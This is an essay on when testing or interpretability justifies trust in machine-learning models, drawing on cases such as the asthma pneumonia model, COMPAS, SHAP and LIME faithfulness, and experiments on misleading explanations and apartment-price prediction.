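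Murdoch and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Suppose 5 in 100 of them died with the intensive care they received, and 15 in 100 would have died without it. A prediction of 5% would have matched the held-back records perfectly, so better testing on such records would not have shown that it was dangerously wrong for deciding whom to send home. Testing the model for that purpose would require outcomes for asthma patients who didn't get intensive care, and the hospitals had good reason to give it to them.

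Shen has a partial answer here too. Someone with level 2 access could find the problem without seeing inside the model, by changing "asthma" from no to yes in a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall. But they would have to think of trying asthma, or else try everything. With 40 yes-or-no features, there are 40 single changes and 780 pairs to try, and the effect of each may differ from patient to patient. The model the researchers actually used showed the effect of each feature separately, so they could read through them all. With either method, someone also needed to know enough medicine to realise that the effect was absurd.

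In other cases nobody can say what the right answer would have been. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of gut bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor would rather monitor the patient closely without treatment. Clinical guidelines don't settle which option is right, and the patient fears bleeding because of past experience.

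Developers can score the system's diagnoses because the clot is either there or not. But as Pozzi and colleagues note, accuracy applies less well to treatment advice, since the choice depends partly on how the patient weighs the risk of bleeding against the risk from the clot. A contract could specify survival after 30 days, which a computer could check, but this would ignore much of what the patient cares about. If the doctor could see that the system gave little weight to the earlier bleeding, the doctor would at least know what the disagreement was about.

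### Trust as reduced monitoring

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) reach a conclusion close to Shen's with a different argument. They hold that people trust a model when they rely on it with little or no monitoring. The pacemaker patient who stops checking their pulse has come to trust the device in this sense.

Monitoring a model less isn't always justified, so they also ask whether the person has good grounds for believing the model is trustworthy. They describe four doctors using the same medical AI. A well-trained doctor who has used it many times and knows its typical errors hardly monitors it, with good reason. A careful doctor also believes it is useful but keeps checking for mistakes. A naive enthusiast doesn't check it, because colleagues like it or the software is easy to use. A doctor who started work a few days ago has no opinion yet and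 checks everything.

Explanations would properly increase a doctor's trust in a model only if they gave the doctor grounds for believing that it is reliable and the doctor therefore monitored it less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that either happens. Developers can establish reliability by testing, whether or not they can explain the model. A doctor who reads an explanation to decide whether a prediction makes sense is monitoring the model more closely, so by this definition the doctor trusts it less.

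They consider the objection that developers may have used explanations to find and fix faults. They reply that the repairs are then what make the model more reliable, and that testing the repaired model will show the improvement. They see no justification for treating an explainable model that has been tested a few times as more reliable than an unexplainable one that has succeeded on a much larger and more varied set of cases.

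However, they think that explanations can give patients a reason to trust the doctor and the model as a pair. For example, a dermatologist and an AI might disagree about whether a patient has skin cancer. The AI is right more often than doctors with the dermatologist's level of experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. An explanation method then highlights the parts of the photograph that most influenced the AI. They are far from the lesion, so the dermatologist ignores the AI this time. The explanation doesn't make the AI more reliable, but it may make the pair more reliable by helping the doctor decide when to ignore the AI, provided that the highlighted parts really did influence it most.

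Ferrario and Loi's negative conclusion follows partly from their definition of trust. If trust also includes a belief about what the model will do, as it does for Jacovi and colleagues, then a doctor can learn from an explanation and trust the model more while still checking it. Their positive conclusion doesn't depend on the definition, and it explains why testing the model alone may not be enough. A hospital usually has the model's score on thousands of cases, but rarely has comparable figures for a particular doctor working with the model. Ferrario and Loi suggest using explainability as a stand-in for that missing evidence. It is a good stand-in only if explanations help people catch mistakes, which has to be tested by experiment.

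### Is reliability enough?

Philosophers have debated for years whether a reliable record can justify relying on a model that nobody understands. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, accepts that some kinds of trust require an explanation, but argues that we should not have those kinds of trust in an AI and that the appropriate kinds don't require one. Ning Fan replied that opacity disqualifies a system from being trusted at all. Robertson (2025) defended Baron in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, summarising Baron's position as allowing trust in unexplainable systems "given a sound inductive basis". Whether the basis is sound depends on how the model is used. The pneumonia model's thousands of past cases were a sound basis for predicting deaths under existing care, but a very bad one for changing that care.

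A theory called computational reliabilism holds that people are justified in believing a model's outputs if the process behind them gives trustworthy results most of the time. According to *Beyond transparency* (2025), the evidence for this comes from outside the algorithm, such as from testing methods and the competence of the experts involved. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) lists three kinds of indicator: technical features such as accuracy and robustness, the use of established scientific knowledge, and fit with the goals that lead different communities to accept AI. The third seems much weaker than the other two, since courts across the United States accepted COMPAS, which did no better than a four-line rule list.

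Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, contrast this theory with transparency. They object that people who use a second model to explain the first need some reason to believe the second, and perhaps a third model to check it. The re-arrest list avoids this regress because it needs no second model. But testing has a similar problem, as the fertility clinics found, because a test can be bad and somebody has to check it too.

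Durán and Pozzi also argue that a model can be reliable without being trustworthy. They cite a network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. Even if that figure were correct, a judge who sent people to prison because of their facial features would violate their rights. This is a good objection to relying on accuracy alone, but it is not an argument for interpretability. To recognize the problem, the judge needs to know only that the input is a photograph of a face, which takes level 1 access.

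*A moving target* raises a more practical difficulty. Reliability can justify deferring to a system that is clearly better than the person using it, but often nobody knows which of them is better. The answer can also depend on how broadly one compares them. A system might diagnose a disease more accurately than doctors do overall but less accurately in people over 80, so a doctor with an 82-year-old patient would be wrong to defer to it because of its overall accuracy.

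*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the reasons that reliability provides as defeasible, meaning that further evidence can override them. This seems right, and it means transparency is still useful, because a doctor who can see why a model made a recommendation is more likely to find such evidence.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, make much the same case for transparency in medicine. They agree that developers can test a black box for reliability and fairness without knowing how it works, but argue that doctors can learn from seeing a model's reasons. In one example, a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into it, discovers a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind. In another case, she might find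 that a model that is right 95% of the time has made a rare mistake about ethnicity, and reject its advice.

In the first case, a doctor who obeyed a black box would have given the same treatment but learned nothing for her next patient. In the second case, she would have followed the mistake. Lim and colleagues regard transparency as one advantage for a hospital to weigh against others, including any extra accuracy a black box offers. They don't claim that it is necessary or always worth having.

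Prince and Savulescu (2025) take a middle position in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* They argue that accuracy and reliability are the only necessary conditions for using a black box in healthcare, but are probably not sufficient. A hospital would also need reasons specific to the decision, such as how serious the consequences are and how closely people are involved.

### When testing is enough

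A person can reasonably trust a model on test results alone under these conditions:

- People can say in advance what counts as a right answer, and can find out afterwards whether the model gave it.
- The test cases resemble those the model will face, and people will treat the new cases in the same way as the old ones.
- The test covers enough cases of every kind that matters, and the results for hard cases are separate from those for easy ones.
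- Somebody repeats the test when the model or the population changes.

The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. To be 95% confident that a model is wrong about fewer than 1 in 100 patients of a certain kind, a hospital would have to test it on about 300 of them without finding a mistake. If such patients make up 1% of all patients, an ordinary sample would need about 30,000 people to include 300 of them. People who can read the model may find a fault in how it handles these patients long before anyone has collected that much data.

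Testing is also not enough when the law entitles someone to reasons. Shen notes that American lenders who refuse credit must identify the main factors behind the applicant's score, and reporting the model's accuracy would not meet that duty.

When the conditions aren't met, understanding the model can help people find out what is wrong with it, but it can't replace the missing evidence. The researchers who saw that the pneumonia model treated asthma as a good sign knew that hospitals shouldn't use it to decide whom to admit. But they still didn't know how many asthma patients would die without intensive care, and they couldn't have learned that from the model.

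## Can an explanation added to a black box support a decision about trust?

When testing isn't enough, people may want to know how a model reaches its predictions, but many hospitals and courts use models that nobody there can understand. A developer can add a post hoc explanation to such a model, but Rudin and colleagues' fifth principle is that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models "if possible", rather than explained black boxes.

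Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the black box, people could use the explanation instead. This argument is convincing for an explanation that imitates the whole model, but a narrower statement, such as "the predicted risk never falls with age", can be completely true even though it couldn't replace the model. If an imitation agrees with the black box in nine cases out of ten, the user still doesn't know in which cases it is wrong.

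In a hypothetical example, a black box makes 1,000 predictions, 950 for sensible reasons and 50 for bad ones, such as a hospital's name printed on a scan. The explanations match what the model did for 90% of the predictions in each group. For the other 10%, they make sensible reasons look strange and bad reasons look sensible.

| | Explanation looks strange | Explanation looks sensible |
|---|---|---|
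| Model's reasons are bad | 45 | 5 |
| Model's reasons are sensible | 95 | 855 |
| Total | 140 | 860 |

The user sees 140 strange explanations. The black box is at fault in 45 cases and the explanation in the other 95, but the user can't tell them apart. Rudin and colleagues call this "double trouble", because the user now has to rely on two models.

Explanation models may also make more mistakes in the cases where mistakes do the most harm. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, they tend to be less accurate near the black box's decision boundary, where a small change in the case would change the prediction. A judge or doctor would most want an explanation in these borderline cases.

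### What the common methods leave out

Local approximation methods such as LIME explain one prediction at a time. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the black box on all of them, and fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. For a loan applicant, the formula might give debt a large weight and age a small one. The formula describes the model only for people similar to that applicant, and somebody has to decide how similar they must be.

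A feature attribution divides a model's prediction among its input features. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a version that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling people why they were refused credit. It starts with an approved reference customer and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time. Each feature's score is its average effect on the prediction across all orders.

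Suppose the reference customer has a 5% risk of default. Switching only debt to the applicant's value raises the risk to 10%, switching only missed payments raises it to 15%, and switching both raises it to 40%. If we switch debt first, it adds 5 percentage points and missed payments add 30. If we switch missed payments first, they add 10 and debt adds 25. The averages are 15 points for debt and 20 for missed payments, which add up to the 35-point difference between the applicant and the reference customer.

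These averages don't show that most of the added risk comes from the combination. An applicant who reads that debt accounts for 15 points might expect a risk of 25% after paying it off, but the model would give 15%.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. One way to make it is to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The map shows which parts mattered, but not what the network did with them. Rudin reproduces two maps for one photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other shows the evidence for "transverse flute", but they look essentially the same. Anyone who saw only the husky map would probably find it reassuring, and Rudin complains that researchers often show only the map for the correct label.

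Rudin and colleagues compare a saliency map to an estate agent who says a house's price depends on its roof and backyard but doesn't explain how. They add that different saliency methods often give different results, so it is unclear which, if any, describes the network correctly.

### Matching predictions with different reasons

An explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still name the wrong features. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that always have the same value. The model uses one and the explanation names the other, so their predictions never differ. Real features are rarely identical, but they can be correlated. For example, a person's postcode may reveal a good deal about their race.

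Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such an explanation could win people's trust. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model for bail decisions should use. The students most wanted it to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court, and most objected to race and gender. Using records of about 32,000 defendants, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that used race and gender but not the two features the students most wanted. They also produced three sets of rules that imitated the model.

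Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model itself or one of the three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Predictions that match the model's | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
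| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only 9.1% of the students who saw the real model accepted it, compared with 88% of those who saw the third explanation, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance.

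Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the third explanation to mislead, so their experiment shows what a dishonest seller could do, but not how often ordinary explanations mislead people. It also gives some support to post hoc explanation. Like the third, the second explanation was separate from the model, but it mentioned race and gender, and the students who saw it distrusted the model about as much as those who saw the model itself. Only one of the six remaining students trusted the model after using a program that let them explore different explanations and ask questions such as how the model treats defendants of different races.

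### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Matching predictions don't show that an explanation is faithful, so researchers often test faithfulness by changing the input. One test, called sufficiency, keeps only the features listed in the explanation and checks whether the model's score stays the same. Another, called comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks whether the score drops. The two tests can give opposite answers, even though both are meant to measure faithfulness.

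Imagine a bank whose model gives a risk score of 0.9 to anyone with both a low income and high debt, or with both missed payments and a short credit history. Everyone else gets 0.1. An applicant has all four problems, and two explanations each name two of them:

| Explanation | Score with only these two features | Score without these two features | Sufficiency test | Comprehensiveness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
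| Low income and high debt | 0.9 | 0.9 | Passes | Fails |
| Low income and missed payments | 0.1 | 0.1 | Fails | Passes |

The first explanation gives a reason that was enough by itself for a refusal. The second is more useful to the applicant because fixing the two problems it lists would get them the loan, while fixing the two in the first would not.

Shanklin and colleagues consider these two tests and a third, which compares predicted with actual changes in the score. They prove that each test can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the other two, and conclude that nobody can test an explanation for faithfulness until someone has decided what it is meant to show. The explanation's purpose should determine that, but a legal duty to explain may have more than one purpose. American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, partly to discourage discrimination and partly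 to show applicants where they fell short. If a lender chooses the test, it could choose one that its explanations pass.

Some tests of explanations are too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that checks whether the scores add up to the change in the prediction. The scores of 15 and 20 in the debt example pass automatically, because the method always makes them add up.

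Removing features also creates unusual inputs. A model's training data may not have included sentences with half their words missing, so its output may change because of the gaps rather than because the missing words mattered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for faithfulness. The attribution must predict, within a stated tolerance, how changes to the input affect the output, and the developers must have trained the model to handle inputs changed in that way. An explanation added to a finished model can meet the second condition only if the developers had already trained the model that way.

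Recent work has also looked for faults in the explanation methods themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses a setting where neither particular words nor their positions should help predict the right answer. If an attribution method still consistently scores some words or positions higher, that bias probably comes from the method.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that SHAP's scores were a weak guide to how much features inside a language model affected its output. The researchers scored 116 features, then altered them and measured the effects. In two versions of the experiment, the correlation between the scores and the size of the effects was 0.26 and 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. The scores did not significantly predict the direction of the effects in either version. SHAP may do better on a model that uses a table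 of loan applicants, but a user would have to test it on that model to know.

### COMPAS

In the arguments over COMPAS, outsiders had to explain a model they couldn't run. The company Northpointe calculated the COMPAS score from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Northpointe had given it the basics of the formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

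Secrecy made mistakes in the inputs hard to challenge. A New York Times article in the AI Incident Database describes Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State who was refused parole because of a high COMPAS score, despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. According to Washington Monthly's *code of silence* (2017), an official had ticked "yes" on question 19 when the answer was "no". Rodríguez could prove the mistake, but without the weights he could not prove that it had affected his score. He therefore compared his results with those of other prisoners, one of whom had the same answers except on that question. A local approximation also relies on comparing similar cases, and a computer could have made this comparison in seconds for anyone with permission to run COMPAS.

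Long forms make such mistakes likely. Rudin estimates that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. The four-line rule list needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, so the same error rate would affect about 3% of cases. But transparency doesn't prevent typing errors. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) mention errors in transparent scores, at least one of which led to the release of someone who committed a murder while on bail.

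Courts have not always required a model's formula to be disclosed. SADO's *How Personal Data and Algorithms Send People to Prison* describes a Wisconsin case in which the court upheld a six-year sentence that drew on a COMPAS risk score, even though the defendant couldn't challenge the formula because it was confidential.

ProPublica's investigation concerned race. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County with what happened over the next two years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the main results, for 7,214 defendants:

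| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled low-risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Northpointe replied that the score was fair by a different measure, because similar proportions of the black and white defendants it labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. Both sides were right about their own measure, and the two measures generally conflict when one group reoffends more often. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 300 of 1,000 in another. The score labels 600 of the first group and 250 of the second as high-risk. In each group, 60% of the people labelled high-risk reoffend, so the score is fair by Northpointe's measure. But it wrongly labels 240 of the 500 people in the first group who do not reoffend, or 48%, and only 100 of the 700 in the second,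 or 14%.

Anyone with the scores and the outcomes could calculate these figures without knowing the formula. ProPublica also made a claim about the formula. It fitted its own model to the scores and concluded that being black raised a person's score even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. ProPublica's model was a post hoc explanation of COMPAS, and Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that it was unfaithful.

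They object that ProPublica's model assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the COMPAS score. To check this, they looked at the lowest score at each age, which usually belonged to someone with no earlier record. Under a straight-line formula, such as the one in Northpointe's documentation, these scores would fall by the same amount each year. Instead, they fell by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, 0.032 from then until 50, and 0.021 after that. Because age and race are correlated in the data, a model that misrepresents the effect of age may attribute some of that effect to race. After subtracting their estimate of the effect of age, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

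Their reconstruction is also uncertain, because they had none of the 22 inputs on work, education and drug use, and only Northpointe could check the result. The public therefore had two conflicting explanations of COMPAS and no way to tell which was right.

Rudin and colleagues say flatly that ProPublica's analysis is wrong, but their criticism applies only to its claim about the formula. The unequal error rates ProPublica found don't depend on that claim, but they don't prove it either, because Rudin, Wang and Coker found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Separately, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in ProPublica's two-year datasets, which many other researchers have used.

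Simpler models predict about as well as COMPAS. The rule list matched its accuracy, and Rudin reports that the two have similar rates of false positives and false negatives. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which a linear model with two features was as accurate and as fair. The rule list may well have unequal error rates for black and white defendants too, since it relies on age and prior offences. But people can see whether it uses race without reconstructing it, and they can argue directly about whether those features are acceptable.

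The COMPAS case is a stronger argument against secrecy than against explaining complicated models. COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, so a court needs the formula rather than a better explanation method.

### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

A court that replaced COMPAS with the rule list would lose no accuracy. Rudin and colleagues say in their third principle that such cases are common, and that there is generally no need to choose between interpretability and accuracy. Rudin reproduces a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, as an example of the opposite belief. The chart shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, but it has no numbers on its axes and is not based on data.

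One of their best examples comes from a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default, then explain it. Rudin and colleagues later used the same data, about 10,000 cases, to produce a decision tree with seven leaves that was right 72% of the time, compared with 73% for the best black box. The black box would get about ten more predictions right for every 1,000 applicants. A lender with a million applicants might care about the extra 10,000, but most applicants would probably prefer a tree they could read.

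Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best possible. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, which limits how accurate any model can be. Many very different models may come within a percentage point of that limit. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a model simple enough for people to understand. Rudin suspects that the set is often large, because different kinds of algorithm tend to score about the same on the same data.

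The argument gives reason to expect that a simple, accurate model exists, but it doesn't guarantee one. For the imaginary robots, for example, a tree needed at least 41 leaves until a program created a better feature.

Murdoch and colleagues point out that requiring a model to be interpretable leaves fewer models to choose from, which can reduce accuracy. They think interpretable models work best when the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and post hoc methods help most when only a complicated model predicts well enough, as in image analysis. Rudin and colleagues accept that there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, especially for very small models, but deny that interpretability in general reduces accuracy.

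Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different meanings of "interpretable." For images, Rudin and her colleagues rely on networks such as ProtoPNet, which match the accuracy of black boxes but are only partially interpretable. If "interpretable" means that a person can follow the whole model, these results do not show that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes on photographs.

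The evidence is better for data in tables. In 2025, Laub and colleagues found that their interpretable insurance model beat black boxes in most comparisons. The same year, Vallon and colleagues found that their constraints on a cancer model did not reduce accuracy when there was plenty of data, although the model still had 100 or more trees, too many to read. Lahav and colleagues' neural network beat the risk score that heart doctors were using, but this is weak evidence for black boxes, because a new interpretable model trained on the same records might also have beaten the old score.

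Being able to read a model can help people make it more accurate. In her work on New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results let her team correct faults in the data, which improved the predictions by much more. Competitions on fixed data don't measure this advantage.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. She also proposes a milder rule that would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The milder rule seems better because people could see the size of any trade-off in each case and argue about whether it was worth it.

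### What an imperfect explanation can still do

Some black boxes will stay in use, either because nothing simpler predicts as well or because their owners won't replace them. Explanations can help people find faults in these models even if some of the explanations are wrong.

Rudin concludes that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can't trust the explanations or the black box. The count at the start of this discussion suggests that this conclusion is too strong. Before seeing an explanation, a user would expect 5% of the predictions to have bad reasons. That figure rises to 32% among predictions with strange explanations and falls to 0.6% among those with sensible ones. A hospital with time to investigate 140 of the 1,000 predictions would find 45 of the 50 with bad reasons by choosing those with strange explanations, but only about seven by choosing at random.

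This works only if the explanation reveals bad reasons about as well as it describes sensible ones. If a seller had designed it to hide the bad reasons, as in the law students' experiment, all 50 might look sensible.

Rudin grants that post hoc explanations can expose some faults. Researchers noticed that a network for reading chest X-rays was using the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of equipment. Rudin says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, which argues against explaining black boxes to win users' trust, also accepts that explanation tools help developers debug models.

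Murdoch and colleagues describe a model that predicted a man called "Mr. Z" was likely to be arrested. An attribution method designed to separate correlated features gave race the highest score, and they take this as evidence that the model discriminated. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS also pointed to race, but its evidence was weaker. The researchers studying Mr. Z knew that race was an input to the model, while ProPublica had to infer what the formula used from the scores and an incomplete set of features.

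Explanations added afterwards are therefore more useful for finding reasons to distrust a model than for showing that it deserves trust. When an explanation looks strange, people can check it, for example by covering the word "portable" and running the network again. But they have no reason to look further when an explanation is reassuring, and the law students who accepted the bail model had no hint that they should ask about race.

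## Does seeing how a model works help people notice its mistakes?

Nearly all the law students who saw the real bail model rejected it, but its fault was easy to see because it listed race and gender among its inputs. Most faults are harder to see. A formula can look reasonable and still give a bad prediction for an unusual case, and the person using it has to notice the mistake when it happens. Researchers have tested whether people notice such mistakes more often when they can see how the model works.

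### Testing whether people understand a model

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complain that much of the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers would declare that some kind of model, such as a rule list, was interpretable, and then work on making it more accurate. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it, in terms a human can understand, so they want evidence from humans. They describe three levels of testing:

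| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the model's help |
| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task | People work out what a model will predict |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | Researchers calculate a formal proxy | Counting the rules in a rule list |

Tests with experts give the strongest evidence because they measure what the developer wants to improve. For a program that gives homework hints, they would measure whether students do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to check, as a baseline, how much explanations written by people help with the same task. But experts' time is expensive, so many researchers recruit lay people instead.

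One task for lay people is forward simulation, in which they see a model or an explanation, along with a new case, and say what the model will predict. Given the re-arrest list and a 24-year-old man with four prior offences, they should answer "re-arrest", because he has more than three. That answer is correct even if he was never arrested again, since the task tests knowledge of the model.

In counterfactual simulation, participants say what would have to change for the model to predict something else. Here, one fewer offence would be enough. This is often harder than predicting the model's output, because it requires more exact knowledge of the model. Someone who had only noticed that the list predicts re-arrest for people with long records could get the man's prediction right, but they would need to know the exact threshold to say how to change it.

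Researchers can also show people two explanations and ask which is better. This test is easy to run, but it may measure only what people like, and they would probably have liked the misleading explanation of the bail model.

Formal proxies are the cheapest measures of interpretability, and a computer can search for models that score well on them, as CORELS does with the number of rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept the use of a proxy once experiments with people have shown that it tracks understanding. Without that evidence, a developer may spend years improving a number that makes no difference to people's understanding. They also point out that proxies don't allow comparisons between different kinds of model. For example, the counts alone don't show whether a model with five features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with five stored examples.

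Researchers still rely heavily on proxies. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a loop that evolves new models and runs 43 interpretability tests on them along the way. One test checks whether a model can reach its prediction in ten operations or fewer, and 81% of the models passed. The researchers kept another 157 tests for the end, a good precaution against models that happen to suit the original 43.

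### Different measures, different results

Researchers who run experiments with people still have to choose whether to measure reported trust, reliance or appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that most recorded behaviour and also collected ratings, such as confidence or trust. Even the studies that measured behaviour used different definitions of overreliance.

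Suppose a person gives a wrong answer, sees that the model gives the same wrong answer, and sticks with it. On what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, this is overreliance, because the final answer matches wrong advice. On the "appropriateness" view, it doesn't count, because the advice didn't change the answer. Ten of the studies took the traditional view and ten took the appropriateness view. The other two took a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on people is good or bad. On that view, this case is "detrimental reliance".

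An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Anna and Ben each answer 100 questions, then see a model's answers and may change their own. Both are right 70 times at first, and the model is right 80 times. The difference is that Ben tends to make the same mistakes as the model:

| Before seeing the advice | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Person and model both right | 55 | 65 |
| Only the model right | 25 | 15 |
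| Only the person right | 15 | 5 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 5 | 15 |

When they disagree with the model, both switch to its answer 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. When they agree with it, they keep their answer. The results are:

| Measure | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that are right | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong advice that matches the final answer | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
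| Own right answers given up for wrong advice | 9 of 15 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| The same, as a share of all disagreements | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

Ben relies on the model too much far more often than Anna by the traditional count in the second row, but they are equal by the appropriateness count in the third. Anna is worse by the formula in the last row, which is the one for overreliance in Raees and Papangelis's appendix. A researcher who compared two groups like this could report any of the three results as "overreliance".

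The third row is the best guide to how people respond to advice, because it covers only cases where their first answer differed from the advice. Researchers can calculate it only if they record that first answer, as 20 of the 22 studies did.

### Guessing the price of an apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), is the most thorough test of whether seeing how a model works helps people. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people in all and registered their hypotheses before each one. The dollar figures here come from the version they published in 2021.

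Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a model. They always saw eight facts about each apartment, including its size and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some had a model that used only two of these facts:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 800 square feet, this gives $890,000. Others had a model that used all eight facts, with the same numbers for bathrooms and square feet and six more for things like the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Half of each group could see these numbers, called coefficients. The other half saw which facts went into the model and what price came out, but not the formula.

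The researchers picked ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Everyone therefore saw the same predictions for these apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model looked on the screen. In most comparisons between a simple model and a black box, this effect is harder to isolate because the two also make different predictions.

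In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then saw 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. A further group had no model at all. On the ten ordinary apartments among the 12, the average results were:

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
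|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible coefficients | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two inputs, hidden coefficients | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, visible coefficients | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight inputs, hidden coefficients | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers expected, people were best at predicting the small visible model. They were worst at predicting the large visible one, even though it is a linear formula with eight terms. Computing its output takes 16 steps of arithmetic, or a couple of minutes with a calculator, while the small model takes four steps. A limit of ten steps would have separated the two correctly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also cite experiments by Lage and colleagues, in which a model's size affected how well lay people could simulate it. Size therefore seems a reasonable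 proxy for how well people can do this particular task.

But people who can calculate a model's prediction don't always do so. Anyone who did the sum for the small model would have been within $50,000 of the rounded prediction, but the average error was $132,000. Many participants must have estimated the prediction instead of calculating it.

The researchers had predicted that people would follow the small visible model more closely than the large hidden one, but they found no significant difference, even though people understood the small model better. Participants reported more confidence in the small visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so measuring confidence alone would have suggested that transparency works. That difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

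People who had a model did much better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its answers. According to the published tables, both versions of the model were off by about $180,000 on average for these apartments.

### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The researchers included the last two apartments in the test to expose a fault. Both models add $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment is. Both predicted $1.5 million for an apartment the researchers invented, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The small model would have predicted $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom.

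People who could see the coefficients were worse at catching this, though the researchers had expected them to be better. The screen showed them that each bathroom added $350,000, yet their estimates averaged about $1.43 million, about $70,000 below the model's price. People with hidden coefficients averaged just over $1.3 million, nearly $200,000 below it.

Nobody knows how much participants should have taken off the model's estimate, because the apartment doesn't exist. A real, ordinary one-bedroom apartment of 788 square feet, used in a later experiment, sold for $1.17 million, so an estimate of $1.3 million for the invented one isn't absurdly high. Still, it is hard to believe that two extra bathrooms in a small apartment are worth $700,000, and the people who saw the coefficients came closest to accepting that figure.

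The other unusual apartment was a real one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, that sold for $649,000. The small model predicted about $1.2 million and the large one about $1.1 million. People with no model did better on this apartment than people who had one. Among people who had a model, the gap between their estimates and the model's was about the same in every group, but their estimates were further from the true price when the coefficients were visible.

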